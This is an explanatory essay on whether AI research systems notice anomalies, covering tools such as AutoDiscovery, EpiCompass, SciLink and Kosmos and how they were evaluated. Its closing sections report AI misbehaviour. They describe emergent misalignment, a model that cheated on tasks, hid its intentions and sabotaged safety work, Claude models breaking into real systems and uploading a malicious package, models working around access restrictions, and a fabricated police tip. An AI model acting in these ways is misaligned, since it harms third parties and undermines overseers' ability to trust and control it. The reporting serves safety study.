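$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{surprises in the branch}}{N} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

*N* is the number of visits to the branch, and *C* sets how much the system favours branches it has rarely tried. With *C* = 1 and 12 visits to the parent, a branch with 4 surprises in 10 visits scores 1.10, while one with no surprises in 2 visits scores 1.58, so the system tries the second branch. If three more tests there produce no surprise, the first branch has the higher score.

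Agarwal and colleagues let the system test 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science. With GPT-4o, the tree search found 5–29% more surprises than four simpler strategies, and it did best on 17 of the datasets. With the reasoning model o4-mini, always extending the most successful branch worked as well as the tree search. Both models are now outdated. The comparison also measures only how efficiently each strategy finds surprises, not whether the surprises are true or important.

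### Whether people were surprised too

To find out whether what surprised the model also surprised people, Agarwal and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. The raters had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics, computing, engineering or natural science. Three raters judged each hypothesis, and each rater typically spent 20 minutes on a set of 20.

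People were surprised by 67% of the results that AutoDiscovery flagged as surprising. When the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model called surprising, interesting or useful, the figures were 11%, 15% and 21%, respectively. The 67% seems inconsistent with the breakdown by raters' knowledge of the subject, because all three groups gave lower figures (62–66%).

The questionnaire asked raters how strongly they believed each hypothesis and whether it was interesting or useful. As the paper describes it, the questionnaire did not show them the results or ask whether they were surprised, so the researchers apparently counted a surprise whenever a rater's belief disagreed with the result. By that measure, someone guessing at random would count as surprised about half the time. AutoDiscovery also selects hypotheses that the model guessed wrong, so raters with similar expectations would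 tend to guess wrong too. The 67% is fair evidence that GPT-4o's expectations resemble those of scientifically trained people, although the paper's term for the raters, "domain experts", somewhat overstates their expertise.

However, the raters found AutoDiscovery's surprises no more interesting or useful than the hypotheses from the other three searches. Agarwal and colleagues argue that interest and usefulness are too subjective to measure well. They may be right, but the study still provides no evidence that surprising results are more valuable than others.

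### Surprises that are not discoveries

AutoDiscovery measures surprise against the model's own beliefs, so a poorly informed model will rate findings as surprising even when specialists already know them. In an example from Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), the system found that breast tumours with a mutation in the gene PIK3CA had fewer mutations in TP53 than chance would predict. The model's mean belief rose from 0.50 to 0.82, which registered as a strong surprise. But a belief of 0.50 means the model had no expectation either way, so the result filled a gap in its knowledge and was not an anomaly. Cancer biologists already knew that the two mutations are typical of different subtypes of breast cancer, which may explain the pattern.

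A model that has learned the literature can filter out familiar results. In Paulson, Stanton and Reitz's *Revealing What Was Missed*, a short report on the same collaboration, the system reproduced several established findings about melanoma and breast cancer and ranked them as unsurprising. The three cancer researchers take this as a sign of accuracy. It shows that the ranking works when the model has learned the literature, but a model could also predict the right answer and then accept a faulty analysis that happened to agree with it.

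Faulty analyses that contradict the model's predictions are a bigger problem, because they look like discoveries. Two members of Agarwal's team checked 175 analyses of one dataset and judged about 98% of them valid and faithfully carried out. But errors will be more common among the surprising results. Suppose 10 of 500 analyses are wrong, and half of the wrong analyses count as surprising, compared with a tenth of the sound ones. The system would then report 49 sound surprises and 5 false ones. Errors would make up 2% of all the analyses but 9% of the surprises, which users read first.

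Weak tests can also mislead the system. An expected effect can fail to appear because it doesn't exist or because the data are too poor to reveal it. With GPT-4o, surprises came more often from hypotheses that the model first judged true and then judged false than from the reverse. One of the paper's sample outputs is a regression on 80 brain donors, which tested whether education changes the relationship between the stage of Alzheimer's disease and a person's score on a cognitive test. It found no effect (p = 0.98), but the software warned that the variables might be too closely related to separate their effects. If the model had expected an effect, this result could have counted as a surprise.

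The World Bank hiring test shows how this differs from noticing an anomaly. If AutoDiscovery were testing the hypothesis that the programme raises scores, it would probably count the result as surprising in the state where the 99s make the programme look harmful, and would then look for more results like it. In the other state, the 99s make the programme look helpful, so the result would match the model's expectation and receive no reward. The reward would not direct the system to the 99s in either state. Likewise, there would be no reward for finding a gorilla in a scatter plot if it did not change the model's belief in the stated hypothesis.

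AutoDiscovery shows that a model can rank results by surprise when the software prompts it for its belief in a hypothesis before and after each analysis. An agent doing other work is not prompted this way, so it has to recognise for itself when a result conflicts with its expectations, often ones it never stated as hypotheses.

### A finding that held up

The best evidence for AutoDiscovery is a finding that researchers checked outside the system. Ai2 (2026) reports that AutoDiscovery analysed The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public dataset on tumours, and found signs of unexpectedly strong immune activity in invasive lobular carcinoma, which accounts for roughly 15% of US breast cancer diagnoses. Doctors had considered this cancer unlikely to respond to immunotherapy. The researchers found the same pattern in an independent group of patients and then confirmed it in the laboratory with tumour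 samples. They published the work as *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*.

An analysis error in the original dataset would be unlikely to reappear in both checks, so this is good evidence that the system can direct scientists to a real effect. It doesn't yet show that these patients would benefit from immunotherapy. It also doesn't show how often the system is right, because Ai2 doesn't say how many other surprises the researchers examined and dropped. By May 2026, users had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses with the public version. Some of that many would be true even if the system ranked them poorly, and in the cancer project specialists decided which ones to pursue.

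### Updating beliefs with earlier findings

The original system asks for the model's prior without telling it what the search has already found. If the system discovers that an effect is absent in one group of patients, it can earn another reward for finding the same absence in a slightly different group. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) address this by showing the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses, with their results, before asking for its prior. They count a result as surprising when the model's mean belief then moves by at least 0.3.

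This reduced the number of surprises by a net total of about 37%, which the paper describes as the share that was spurious. Of the original surprises, 53.5% disappeared, but new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared because an earlier finding had led the model to expect the wrong result. The team also asked specialists in neuroscience and social science about 76 of the system's surprises. For 21 of these (28%), the specialists agreed that earlier findings already pointed to the result.

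With only the reward changed, the search found almost the same number of genuine surprises as before. The team then changed how the system chooses its next hypothesis. It now discards near-duplicates, favors hypotheses unlike those it has tested, and skips any for which the earlier findings shift the model's belief by more than 0.2. Together these changes produced 31% more surprises by the stricter measure, or about 41 more in a run of 500 tests. Removing duplicates accounted for roughly half the gain.

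The last of these rules can make mistakes harder to find. Suppose a coding error leads the system to conclude that a drug works. The model will then predict that the drug works in related groups too, and because its belief has shifted, the system will skip the tests that could expose the error. The paper acknowledges that the method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting when there is conflicting evidence. Updating beliefs reduces repetition, but it doesn't help the system distinguish a discovery from a mistake.

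### Checking every hypothesis against every experiment

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng et al., 2026) relies less on the model's opinion. Its scaffold, EpiCompass, requires each hypothesis to be a formula or program that makes numerical predictions. After every experiment, the software compares each hypothesis's predictions with all the results so far and labels each hypothesis-result pair "support", "conflict" or "neutral". In a task about enzyme reactions, for example, a prediction within 6% of the measurement counts as support.

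The model reads these labels and divides its confidence among the hypotheses. It also receives a list of open problems, such as experiments that no hypothesis explains, inputs it has never varied, and pairs of hypotheses that no experiment has distinguished. It then drafts four new hypotheses and chooses the one that best fits the evidence and suggests a promising direction to explore. When it first tries to submit an answer, the software shows it the complete record and lets it reconsider.

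Yu and colleagues compared EpiCompass with an ordinary agent that had the same limit on experiments. The table gives the share of hidden laws that each recovered.

| Model | Altered laws of physics (NewtonBench) | Enzyme reactions (ActiveSciBench-Chem) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% → 60.9% | 64.2% → 79.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% → 53.0% | 87.7% → 90.1% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% → 72.1% | 69.1% → 85.2% |

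They also classified the errors of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 243 runs on the physics tasks. The share of runs in which the agent recognised conflicting evidence but kept its hypothesis fell from 15.7% to 9.5%, and the share in which it made claims that its own data didn't support fell from 25.1% to 19.8%. The share in which it didn't explore widely enough fell less, from 16.9% to 14.8%. An explicit "conflict" label seems to help with revision, the step at which the agent in the NMR example failed, but many failures remain even when the model is given the label.

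In a third set of tasks, with simulated particles that obey unfamiliar laws, EpiCompass improved Gemini 3.7 Flash's predictions but not its written explanations. Its prediction error fell to a tenth of the ordinary agent's, but its explanations scored 0.51 out of 1, compared with 0.54 for the ordinary agent.

This kind of audit would catch some of AutoDiscovery's mistakes, such as a conclusion that contradicts an earlier analysis. But Yu and colleagues did not test it on AutoDiscovery's datasets, and most hypotheses about real data don't predict exact numbers. Like EvoSCM, the audit assumes the measurements are correct, so a corrupted file could lead the model to abandon a true hypothesis.

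### Comparing observations with the literature

SciLink, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, judges novelty against published research instead of a model's beliefs. *Operationalizing Serendipity* (Yao, Samantray and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which is designed to catch findings unrelated to an experiment's purpose. Specialised image-analysis programs first measure features in microscope data, such as the positions of atoms. A language model turns the measurements into short claims and rewrites each one as a question, such as whether anyone has observed a certain defect in a certain material. A second AI system searches the literature for an answer, and another model scores the claim from 1 (textbook knowledge) to 5 (a challenge to established theory).

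The paper gives three examples:

| Sample | What SciLink reported | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Single layer of molybdenum disulfide | Missing sulfur atoms arranged in lines | 2 |
| Disordered sheet of reduced graphene oxide | Areas of high current linked to oxygen groups or structural defects | 3 |
| Thin film of an organic semiconductor | Separate regions that emit different light | 2 |

A score of 2 means somebody had already reported the finding, and 3 means similar but not identical work exists. SciLink therefore found nothing clearly new. Yao and colleagues say the examples were meant to demonstrate the system, not to report discoveries. The low scores could still keep a researcher from pursuing a known result. For the semiconductor film, SciLink also recommended a finer scan of the brightest spots, in case their detailed structure was new.

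The literature search can only rate observations that the system turns into claims, so much depends on which claims it makes. In the graphene example, the system didn't propose that wrinkles in the sheet cause some of the electronic variation until a human expert told it to consider them. That claim also scored 3.

High scores would need checking too. Yao and colleagues write that the analysis agents sometimes read too much into the data because they are looking for interesting features. The literature search did not examine figures, so it could rate a finding as new even when a published image contained the evidence. An artefact of a particular microscope might also score well, since nobody would have published it as a property of the material.

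SciLink comes closer than AutoDiscovery to noticing anomalies during other work, because it doesn't need a hypothesis before it examines an image. But its instructions still tell it to look for notable features, and the paper doesn't report how many SciLink misses or how many false alarms it raises. Yao and colleagues say a proper test would require a large amount of unpublished data. An easier first test would be to plant rare defects in some images and instrument faults in others, and count how often SciLink reported each one correctly.

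## Scientists' ratings and records of AI-run research

Systems like AutoDiscovery rank results by surprise, but scientists can also ask a language model for ideas. Those ideas influence what the scientists measure, and therefore which anomalies could turn up. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had working scientists rate such ideas.

Bao and colleagues collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted before journal review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted the puzzle behind each paper, the background and the authors' own hypotheses. The researchers then gave the puzzle and background to 26 other models and asked each for as many hypotheses as the paper's authors had stated. Each paper's authors received five of the models' hypotheses and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being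 true and their own willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers, producing 25,139 sets of ratings.

### Hypotheses that predict no effect

Bao and colleagues counted how often people and models proposed a substantive null hypothesis, which predicts that an expected effect is absent. Researchers usually hope to reject the null hypothesis of an ordinary significance test, but a substantive null is the prediction itself. The papers' authors proposed a substantive null in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed one much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed one, none of the models did. The gap remained when the models received the paper's whole introduction, and research agents that could search the web also rarely proposed a substantive null.

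The comparison favours the authors, who had experience and preliminary results that the models lacked. Someone who has already seen signs that a treatment does nothing can easily predict a null result. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that models seldom propose null results because scientists rarely publish them, so the training text contains few. Training models to please users could be another cause, but models without that training did not consistently propose more nulls.

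This result concerns what models propose before they see data. A model that never predicts that an effect will be absent may still report that it is, as GPT-4o did in AutoDiscovery's runs. The practical risk is that nobody runs the study that would show the effect is absent.

The scientists' own preferences add to that risk. When a scientist rated one idea a point higher than another for probability, their willingness to pursue it rose by 0.31 points on average, compared with only 0.12 for an extra point for novelty. So scientists were less likely to take up a model's unexpected idea than a safe one.

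Bao and colleagues also had three AI systems from 2025 rate the hypotheses. The AI ratings correlated only weakly with the scientists' (at most 0.35) and clustered a little above the middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas harsh scores. The AI judges also preferred AI-generated hypotheses. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the models' hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 for novelty and the authors' own hypotheses 4.36. The scientists rated only the models' hypotheses, so their ratings can't show which group was more novel.

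### Null statements in 39 million papers

Bao and colleagues analysed the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 to find out whether published research was changing in the same direction. They used a program to search each abstract for any statement of no effect, no relationship or no difference. On average, 74% of medical abstracts and 77% of social-science abstracts had no such statement. That share had been falling before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but then rose in both fields. It rose more in medicine, where more papers use or study AI.

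The analysis measured a change in the wording of abstracts. To attribute that change to ChatGPT, one would have to know that the authors used AI, that it affected their choice of hypotheses, and that those hypotheses led to fewer null results. The analysis did not identify which papers' authors had used AI in this way. Human readers also couldn't reliably tell whether a null statement in an abstract reflected a prediction, a result or a convention of reporting.

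AI could also have reduced null statements without affecting anyone's hypotheses. It may have drawn researchers towards subjects with very large datasets, where even small effects reach statistical significance. Bao and colleagues tested another such explanation, that AI removes null statements when it polishes a text, by having a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019. The share of null statements did not change. Other things also changed after 2022. For example, medical research moved on from the pandemic, which could have changed the mix of studies.

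Bao and colleagues call this analysis descriptive and say that a causal claim would require knowing who used AI. Their warning elsewhere in the paper that "nulls disappear from the literature" therefore goes further than the trend supports. Comparing papers with and without disclosed AI use from the same field and year would be more informative, although researchers who disclose AI use may differ in other ways from those who don't.

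### Research by agents in 35 laboratories

Agents that carry out research themselves report many null results. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for discussing preprints. The experiment grew from one laboratory to five and then 35, and produced 936 studies. People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents posted their studies to a shared server, reviewed one another's work and exchanged around 9,500 messages. Most of the experiments trained or examined small open language models, so other agents could check a result by running the code.

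Only 22.6% of the studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported, so the agents evidently did not just report what they had predicted. The experiment's rules may have helped, since they eventually gave negative results the same credit as positive ones.

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 corrections, often within hours of announcing a result. According to Maier, nobody required them to do this. These corrections are some of the best evidence that agents can revise a conclusion during real work, but they don't show how often agents catch their errors. The other 42 agents may have made no errors or may have missed them, and the 20 may have missed others.

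Checks by other agents caught more errors, depending on what the checker could see. One laboratory founded a journal with AI referees, who read only the text of each paper. When the referees were unavailable because credit had run out, the agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious flaw in each:

- In one, the program that checked the answers looked them up in the answer key.
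- In another, the prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover.
- In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The agent had not noticed the leak until it read about similar faults in other papers.

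The referees who read only text did much worse. They identified the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because these discussed the problem. If half of a journal's submissions were faulty, an objection from such a referee would be right only about 52% of the time (11 out of 21).

Running code helped separate the referees' good criticisms from the bad ones. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned a paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Several criticisms may have concerned the same paper, so these figures don't mean that half the papers were wrong. In separate audits, agents recalculated main findings from saved outputs and reproduced every one they tested. These results don't conflict, because a number can match the saved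 output even if the experiment doesn't support the claim.

The agents had the most trouble interpreting their results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, they treated the lack of statistical significance as proof that no effect existed. This mistake can lead them to conclude from weak data that a real effect is absent. In another case, a server received too many requests and returned thousands of error messages, which agents plotted as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. They detected and reported the anomaly but did not investigate it enough to learn that it came from their equipment.

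### How the researchers judged novelty

Ahmad and colleagues compared 202 of the agents' papers with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models scored the full texts out of 10, with authorship hidden.

| Quality | Agents' score minus humans' score |
|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail for reproducing the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
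| Novelty | −0.39 |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans' research. But Maier points out that the agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for repeating experiments. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

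There are also reasons to distrust the judges. The agents' journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of its submissions, which is hard to reconcile with a two-point lead for matching claims to evidence. The Gemini judges saw only text, as did the referees who couldn't tell a corrected paper from a faulty one. Bao and colleagues found that AI judges disagreed with experts about novelty, so a difference of 0.39 points means little.

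Ahmad and colleagues found a much larger gap in research on continual learning, which is about teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. They compared 125 studies by agents with 166 human papers accepted at leading conferences. Some 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or type of problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. And 76% of the human papers proposed a solution that beat the best existing one, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test system that the agents had built themselves.

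This gap is too large to dismiss, but the comparison is uneven. Conference reviewers had already rejected many human papers, often for lack of novelty, while nobody had filtered the agents' studies this way. The 90% and 20% figures also count new methods and benchmarks along with new phenomena, so they don't measure how often agents discovered something unexpected.

### Kosmos

Some companies have announced discoveries by AI systems. These could be stronger evidence that AI systems notice anomalies unprompted, but not if the system was answering a question someone gave it, even if the finding was new to science.

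Kosmos is an AI system from Edison Scientific that analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours at a time. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) highlight seven of its discoveries in *Kosmos*. Three reproduced findings that the system had not looked up during the run, and four added something new, such as a proposed mechanism for the ageing of neurons. A scientist supplied the dataset and research objective in every case, so the system was answering set questions, though broad ones.

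In one run, Kosmos analysed data from mice. Researchers had protected the mice's brains from injury by activating nerve cells that lower body temperature, and they asked which chemical changes might explain the protection. Kosmos found that some building blocks of nucleotides, which cells use to make DNA and store energy, had decreased while the finished nucleotides had increased. It concluded that the cooled brain was recycling nucleotides to save energy. The scientists who collected the data had reached the same conclusion but had not published it when Kosmos analysed their file.

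Kosmos found the main pattern itself, as nobody had told it to look at nucleotides. Its estimates of the changes were almost identical to the scientists', as one would expect from a correct analysis of the same measurements. Its explanation is harder to credit to the data alone, because its literature search found earlier work linking nucleotide recycling to cold and lack of oxygen, and the result fitted that work. Kosmos also ruled out the possibility that the brain was making new nucleotides, but Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data weren't enough to settle this. The measurements showed the amount of each chemical at one moment, not how quickly the brain was producing it.

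Experts checked 102 statements from three of Kosmos's reports and judged 79.4% accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis, 82.1% for those based on the literature, and 57.9% for those that combined the two into an interpretation. The last figure is imprecise because the sample was small (it matches 11 correct statements out of 19), but it fits the pattern among the agents in the 35 laboratories, which also calculated more reliably than they interpreted. Unreliable interpretation is a problem for anyone hoping to learn from an anomaly, because an anomaly needs to be interpreted. The experts also checked only what Kosmos wrote, so an anomaly that it overlooked would not have lowered its score.

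### Anthropic's repeat pattern

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first discovery from a molecular-biology laboratory it had opened that year. The main facts are from MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, the Japanese version of James O'Donnell's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* A system of 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours and found a repeating DNA pattern around a known enzyme. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, adds that the pattern was in the genetic code of viruses. Anthropic said nobody had described this particular pattern before and compared it to the one that led to CRISPR gene editing.

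Some biologists objected. In a widely shared post that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed, one wrote that finding a cluster of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part. Critics also pointed to earlier work on the subject. Their complaint is partly about follow-up, since a repeat near an enzyme matters only once somebody learns what it does.

The pattern was an unprompted discovery if the agents were investigating the enzyme for another reason, but not if Anthropic had told them to search for unusual arrangements of genes. Anthropic says that agents in the laboratory read about difficult biological problems and form hypotheses, which human scientists then test in experiments. That sounds more like a directed search, so the announcement is weak evidence that the agents noticed something unprompted, even if the pattern proves important.

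### Errors in the physicists' solutions

A test in theoretical physics provides firmer evidence that an AI system can be right when experts expect something else. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 50 unpublished research problems, each with a hard-to-guess answer that an expert had worked out. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, solved 49. Its score was lower at first because several of its answers differed from the experts'. When Chandra and colleagues rechecked these problems and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

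Astra did not notice these errors, because it was answering a set question and never saw the experts' solutions. The people marking the answers found the anomaly and followed it up. The case is still relevant to how graders should treat a disagreement between a strong model and an answer key. Zhang and Li's AI judges followed the key even when an agent's own analysis contradicted it, and a grader who did the same here would have marked correct physics as wrong.

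Two other results bear more directly on how agents treat the information they receive. In one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took the starting data for its calculation from a related paper instead of using the data specified in the problem. It did not make this mistake without web access, but each agent attempted each problem only once under each condition, so the difference may be due to chance. Using the paper's data is the same kind of error as describing the familiar version of a plot instead of the one supplied. Astra raised two false alarms when it had no web access, rejecting solvable problems as impossible.

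In the only one of the 50 problems that no agent solved, the agents had to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a researcher having to work out the physics behind slightly imprecise data, even if that means bending some rules. This problem is probably the closest of the 50 to explaining an anomaly. However, the solution also depended on a play on words in the question, so the failure is weak evidence about data analysis in general.

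Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after somebody has chosen what to ask. In their experience, agents are poor at changing direction when a problem turns out to be too hard, and the new problems they suggest are full of details that physicists find uninteresting. Chandra and colleagues have not measured either weakness. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on whole physics projects, gives their view some support. An analysis of 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra found that most failures did not come from mistakes in physics. The agent more often missed the key literature, failed to give a good reason for the project, or lacked physical intuition.

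### Why published successes are a poor guide

The clearest report of a model catching a problem in real data is a two-sentence customer quotation on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Science (beta)*. The customer says that the software "immediately found a laboratory virus contaminant" in the team's RNA data, which record how active each gene is, after the team had struggled with the problem for most of a year. If true, this was a valuable catch of exactly the kind that the World Bank applicants missed. But the customer doesn't say what the team asked for, and after struggling for so long, they may well have told Claude that something was wrong.

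AutoDiscovery's finding about lobular breast cancer is stronger evidence, because researchers confirmed it outside the system. But AutoDiscovery made the finding while searching for surprises, not during other work.

These examples also can't show what share of anomalies a system finds, because missed anomalies leave almost no record. Somebody may publish or advertise an anomaly that a system finds, but when a system misses one, the user usually receives an ordinary-looking result and has nothing to report.

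Suppose one system detects 1% of anomalies and another detects 50%, and that the developer publishes a success whenever there is at least one. If a system analyses *n* datasets that each contain an anomaly, and *d* is its detection rate, then:

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-d)^n$$

| Datasets with an anomaly | Chance of a success at 1% detection | Chance of a success at 50% detection | Likelihood ratio |
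|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| 10 | 10% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 100 | 63% | Almost 100% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1.0 |

If the developer chose a single dataset in advance, a success on it would be strong evidence for the better system. If users have tried the system on 1,000 such datasets, at least one success is almost certain with either system, so reading about one is very weak evidence of which system they have. Popular products have far more than 1,000 users. A success still proves that the system can find an anomaly of that kind, which matters to anyone who doubted it.

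Accounts of human discoveries are selected in the same way. Histories of science describe many researchers who followed up an odd result and few who discarded one, because most who discarded one never learned what they had missed. Published AI failures are selected too, since researchers tend to print their clearest examples, such as the agent described by Ríos-García and colleagues that ruled out an isopropyl ester and then submitted it. A fair comparison between people and AI therefore can't rest on famous cases from either side.

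Researchers need to know how many anomalies a system missed to estimate its detection rate. They can plant anomalies, as Posit did, or give the system old data in which people later found something unexpected. Kosmos's reproductions of unpublished findings are close to the second method, and would yield a rate if the developers chose the datasets in advance and reported every attempt. The data, code and chat logs of the 936 studies are public, so somebody could also pick studies at random, search the saved outputs for anomalies, and count how many the agents had mentioned. The searcher would miss some anomalies that the agents also missed, so this detection rate would probably be too high.

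## How far AI safety research depends on unexpected findings

An overlooked anomaly in AI safety research may be the first sign that a widely used model is dangerous. Safety researchers study whether models are aligned, meaning they behave as helpfully, honestly and harmlessly as their developers intend. They test models, retrain them and read their traces, and some of this work may pass to automated alignment researchers, agents that would run such studies. These agents will need to notice things nobody asked about if researchers often come across serious failures while studying something else. Carefully answering each question they receive will be enough if planned tests uncover nearly all such failures.

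### A hostile model in a study of code

One of the field's best-known results was unexpected. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, and his colleagues gave an aligned GPT model a small amount of extra training on code with undisclosed security holes. Afterwards the model deceived users, gave malicious advice and sometimes praised the Nazis, on subjects that had nothing to do with code. The team published the effect in February 2025 and named it emergent misalignment.

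The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment say they found it by accident. They had trained models on insecure code to study whether a model can describe habits it picked up in training, and noticed that these models rated themselves as poorly aligned with human values. They followed up with open questions unrelated to code, rather than treating the rating as one more self-description. Before publishing, they also asked other safety researchers to rate how surprising each result on a list of possible results would be. The list included the real results, which were rated as highly surprising.

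In an interview recorded in mid-2026 for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Evans told Zershaaneh Qureshi that nobody can yet fully explain the effect. Neural networks can learn very specific habits, so the model could have learned to write insecure code and otherwise stayed the same. Evans's leading explanation is that a chatbot plays the character of an assistant and the extra training changes which character it plays.

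A generally malicious assistant and one that is malicious only when writing Python would both produce the insecure code. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore about 1, and by Bayes' rule the code barely changes their relative odds. If the text the model first learned from makes general malice 100 times as probable as the strange, narrow kind, the odds are still about 100 to 1 after the model has seen the code. When OpenAI repeated the experiment, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona", which fits this explanation.

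### Tests for a failure that has a name

After the discovery, researchers could look for the failure on purpose. Evans's team asked whether a model could become misaligned even if its training data contained nothing bad. They trained one on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite soup and a favourite composer, Wagner. The facts identified Adolf Hitler only when taken together. The trained model said its name was Adolf Hitler and talked about reclaiming territory for Germany, although the team had kept politics out of the data. They got a similar effect with early US presidents, who appear much less often in models' training text.

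A filter that checks training examples one at a time would pass all 90 facts. Evans told Qureshi that a person who read several of them might well guess that they described Hitler, but a model could recognise historical figures far too obscure for a human reviewer to identify.

In another experiment, the team trained a model on recipes. Most were normal, but those with fish or seafood included a harmful ingredient. The model then behaved normally unless a question had something to do with the sea. It suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

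A researcher could miss such a pattern even with the evidence in a results file. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 test questions mention the sea, and that the model gives harmful answers to 20 of those and to none of the others. The overall rate of harmful answers is 0.2%, which looks like noise, but the rate for questions about the sea is 40%. An agent asked how often the model is harmful could correctly report 0.2% and leave out the most important finding, that all the harmful answers were to questions about the sea.

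Anthropic found emergent misalignment in a more realistic setting. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes the company's November 2025 paper, in which researchers trained a model on coding tasks used in developing Claude. The model learned to cheat on the tasks, then began to hide its intentions and cooperate with malicious actors. When the researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

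Evans's team designed these later experiments to test for a failure they already knew about, so the results are not further accidental discoveries. But the team would have had little reason to train a model on someone's taste in soup if they hadn't first followed up the odd self-ratings.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed several failures that its planned tests had not covered. In cybersecurity exercises, Claude models had to retrieve hidden information from a target machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but an outside partner's misconfigured software left them online, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Claude Mythos 5, for example, uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python users install software, and fifteen systems installed it.

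Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs because OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The review found three break-ins, but the AI agent used for the search missed some of the relevant traces. Anthropic's staff came across the missing traces in August while assembling files for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Those traces recorded a fourth break-in, from January.

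In September, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release tests "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. But it wrote that the behaviour wasn't a new kind of misalignment. It identified two problems, recklessness and biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing), and its earlier reports had described milder cases of both.

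### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four less severe kinds of misbehaviour. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic classes most of these actions as "persistence", meaning Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

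One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. On the night of July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder. It wrote in the tip form that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" nearby. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing Anthropic's report, points out that the website gave no description of the perpetrator. Anyone who had compared the tip with the page could have seen that the model had made it up.

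ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28, 72 days after its model submitted it, and told the police on October 7. The police then found the tip in their records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached a detective.

The police statement gives the date of Anthropic's discovery but not the method, so it's unclear from this case whether the company found the tip through a deliberate search or by chance. An earlier search had not brought the tip to public attention. By September 9, Anthropic had scanned about 481 million traces and reported no other case as severe as the four break-ins. It considers the false tip much less severe, so the scan may have covered that trace without the report mentioning the tip, or may have missed it.

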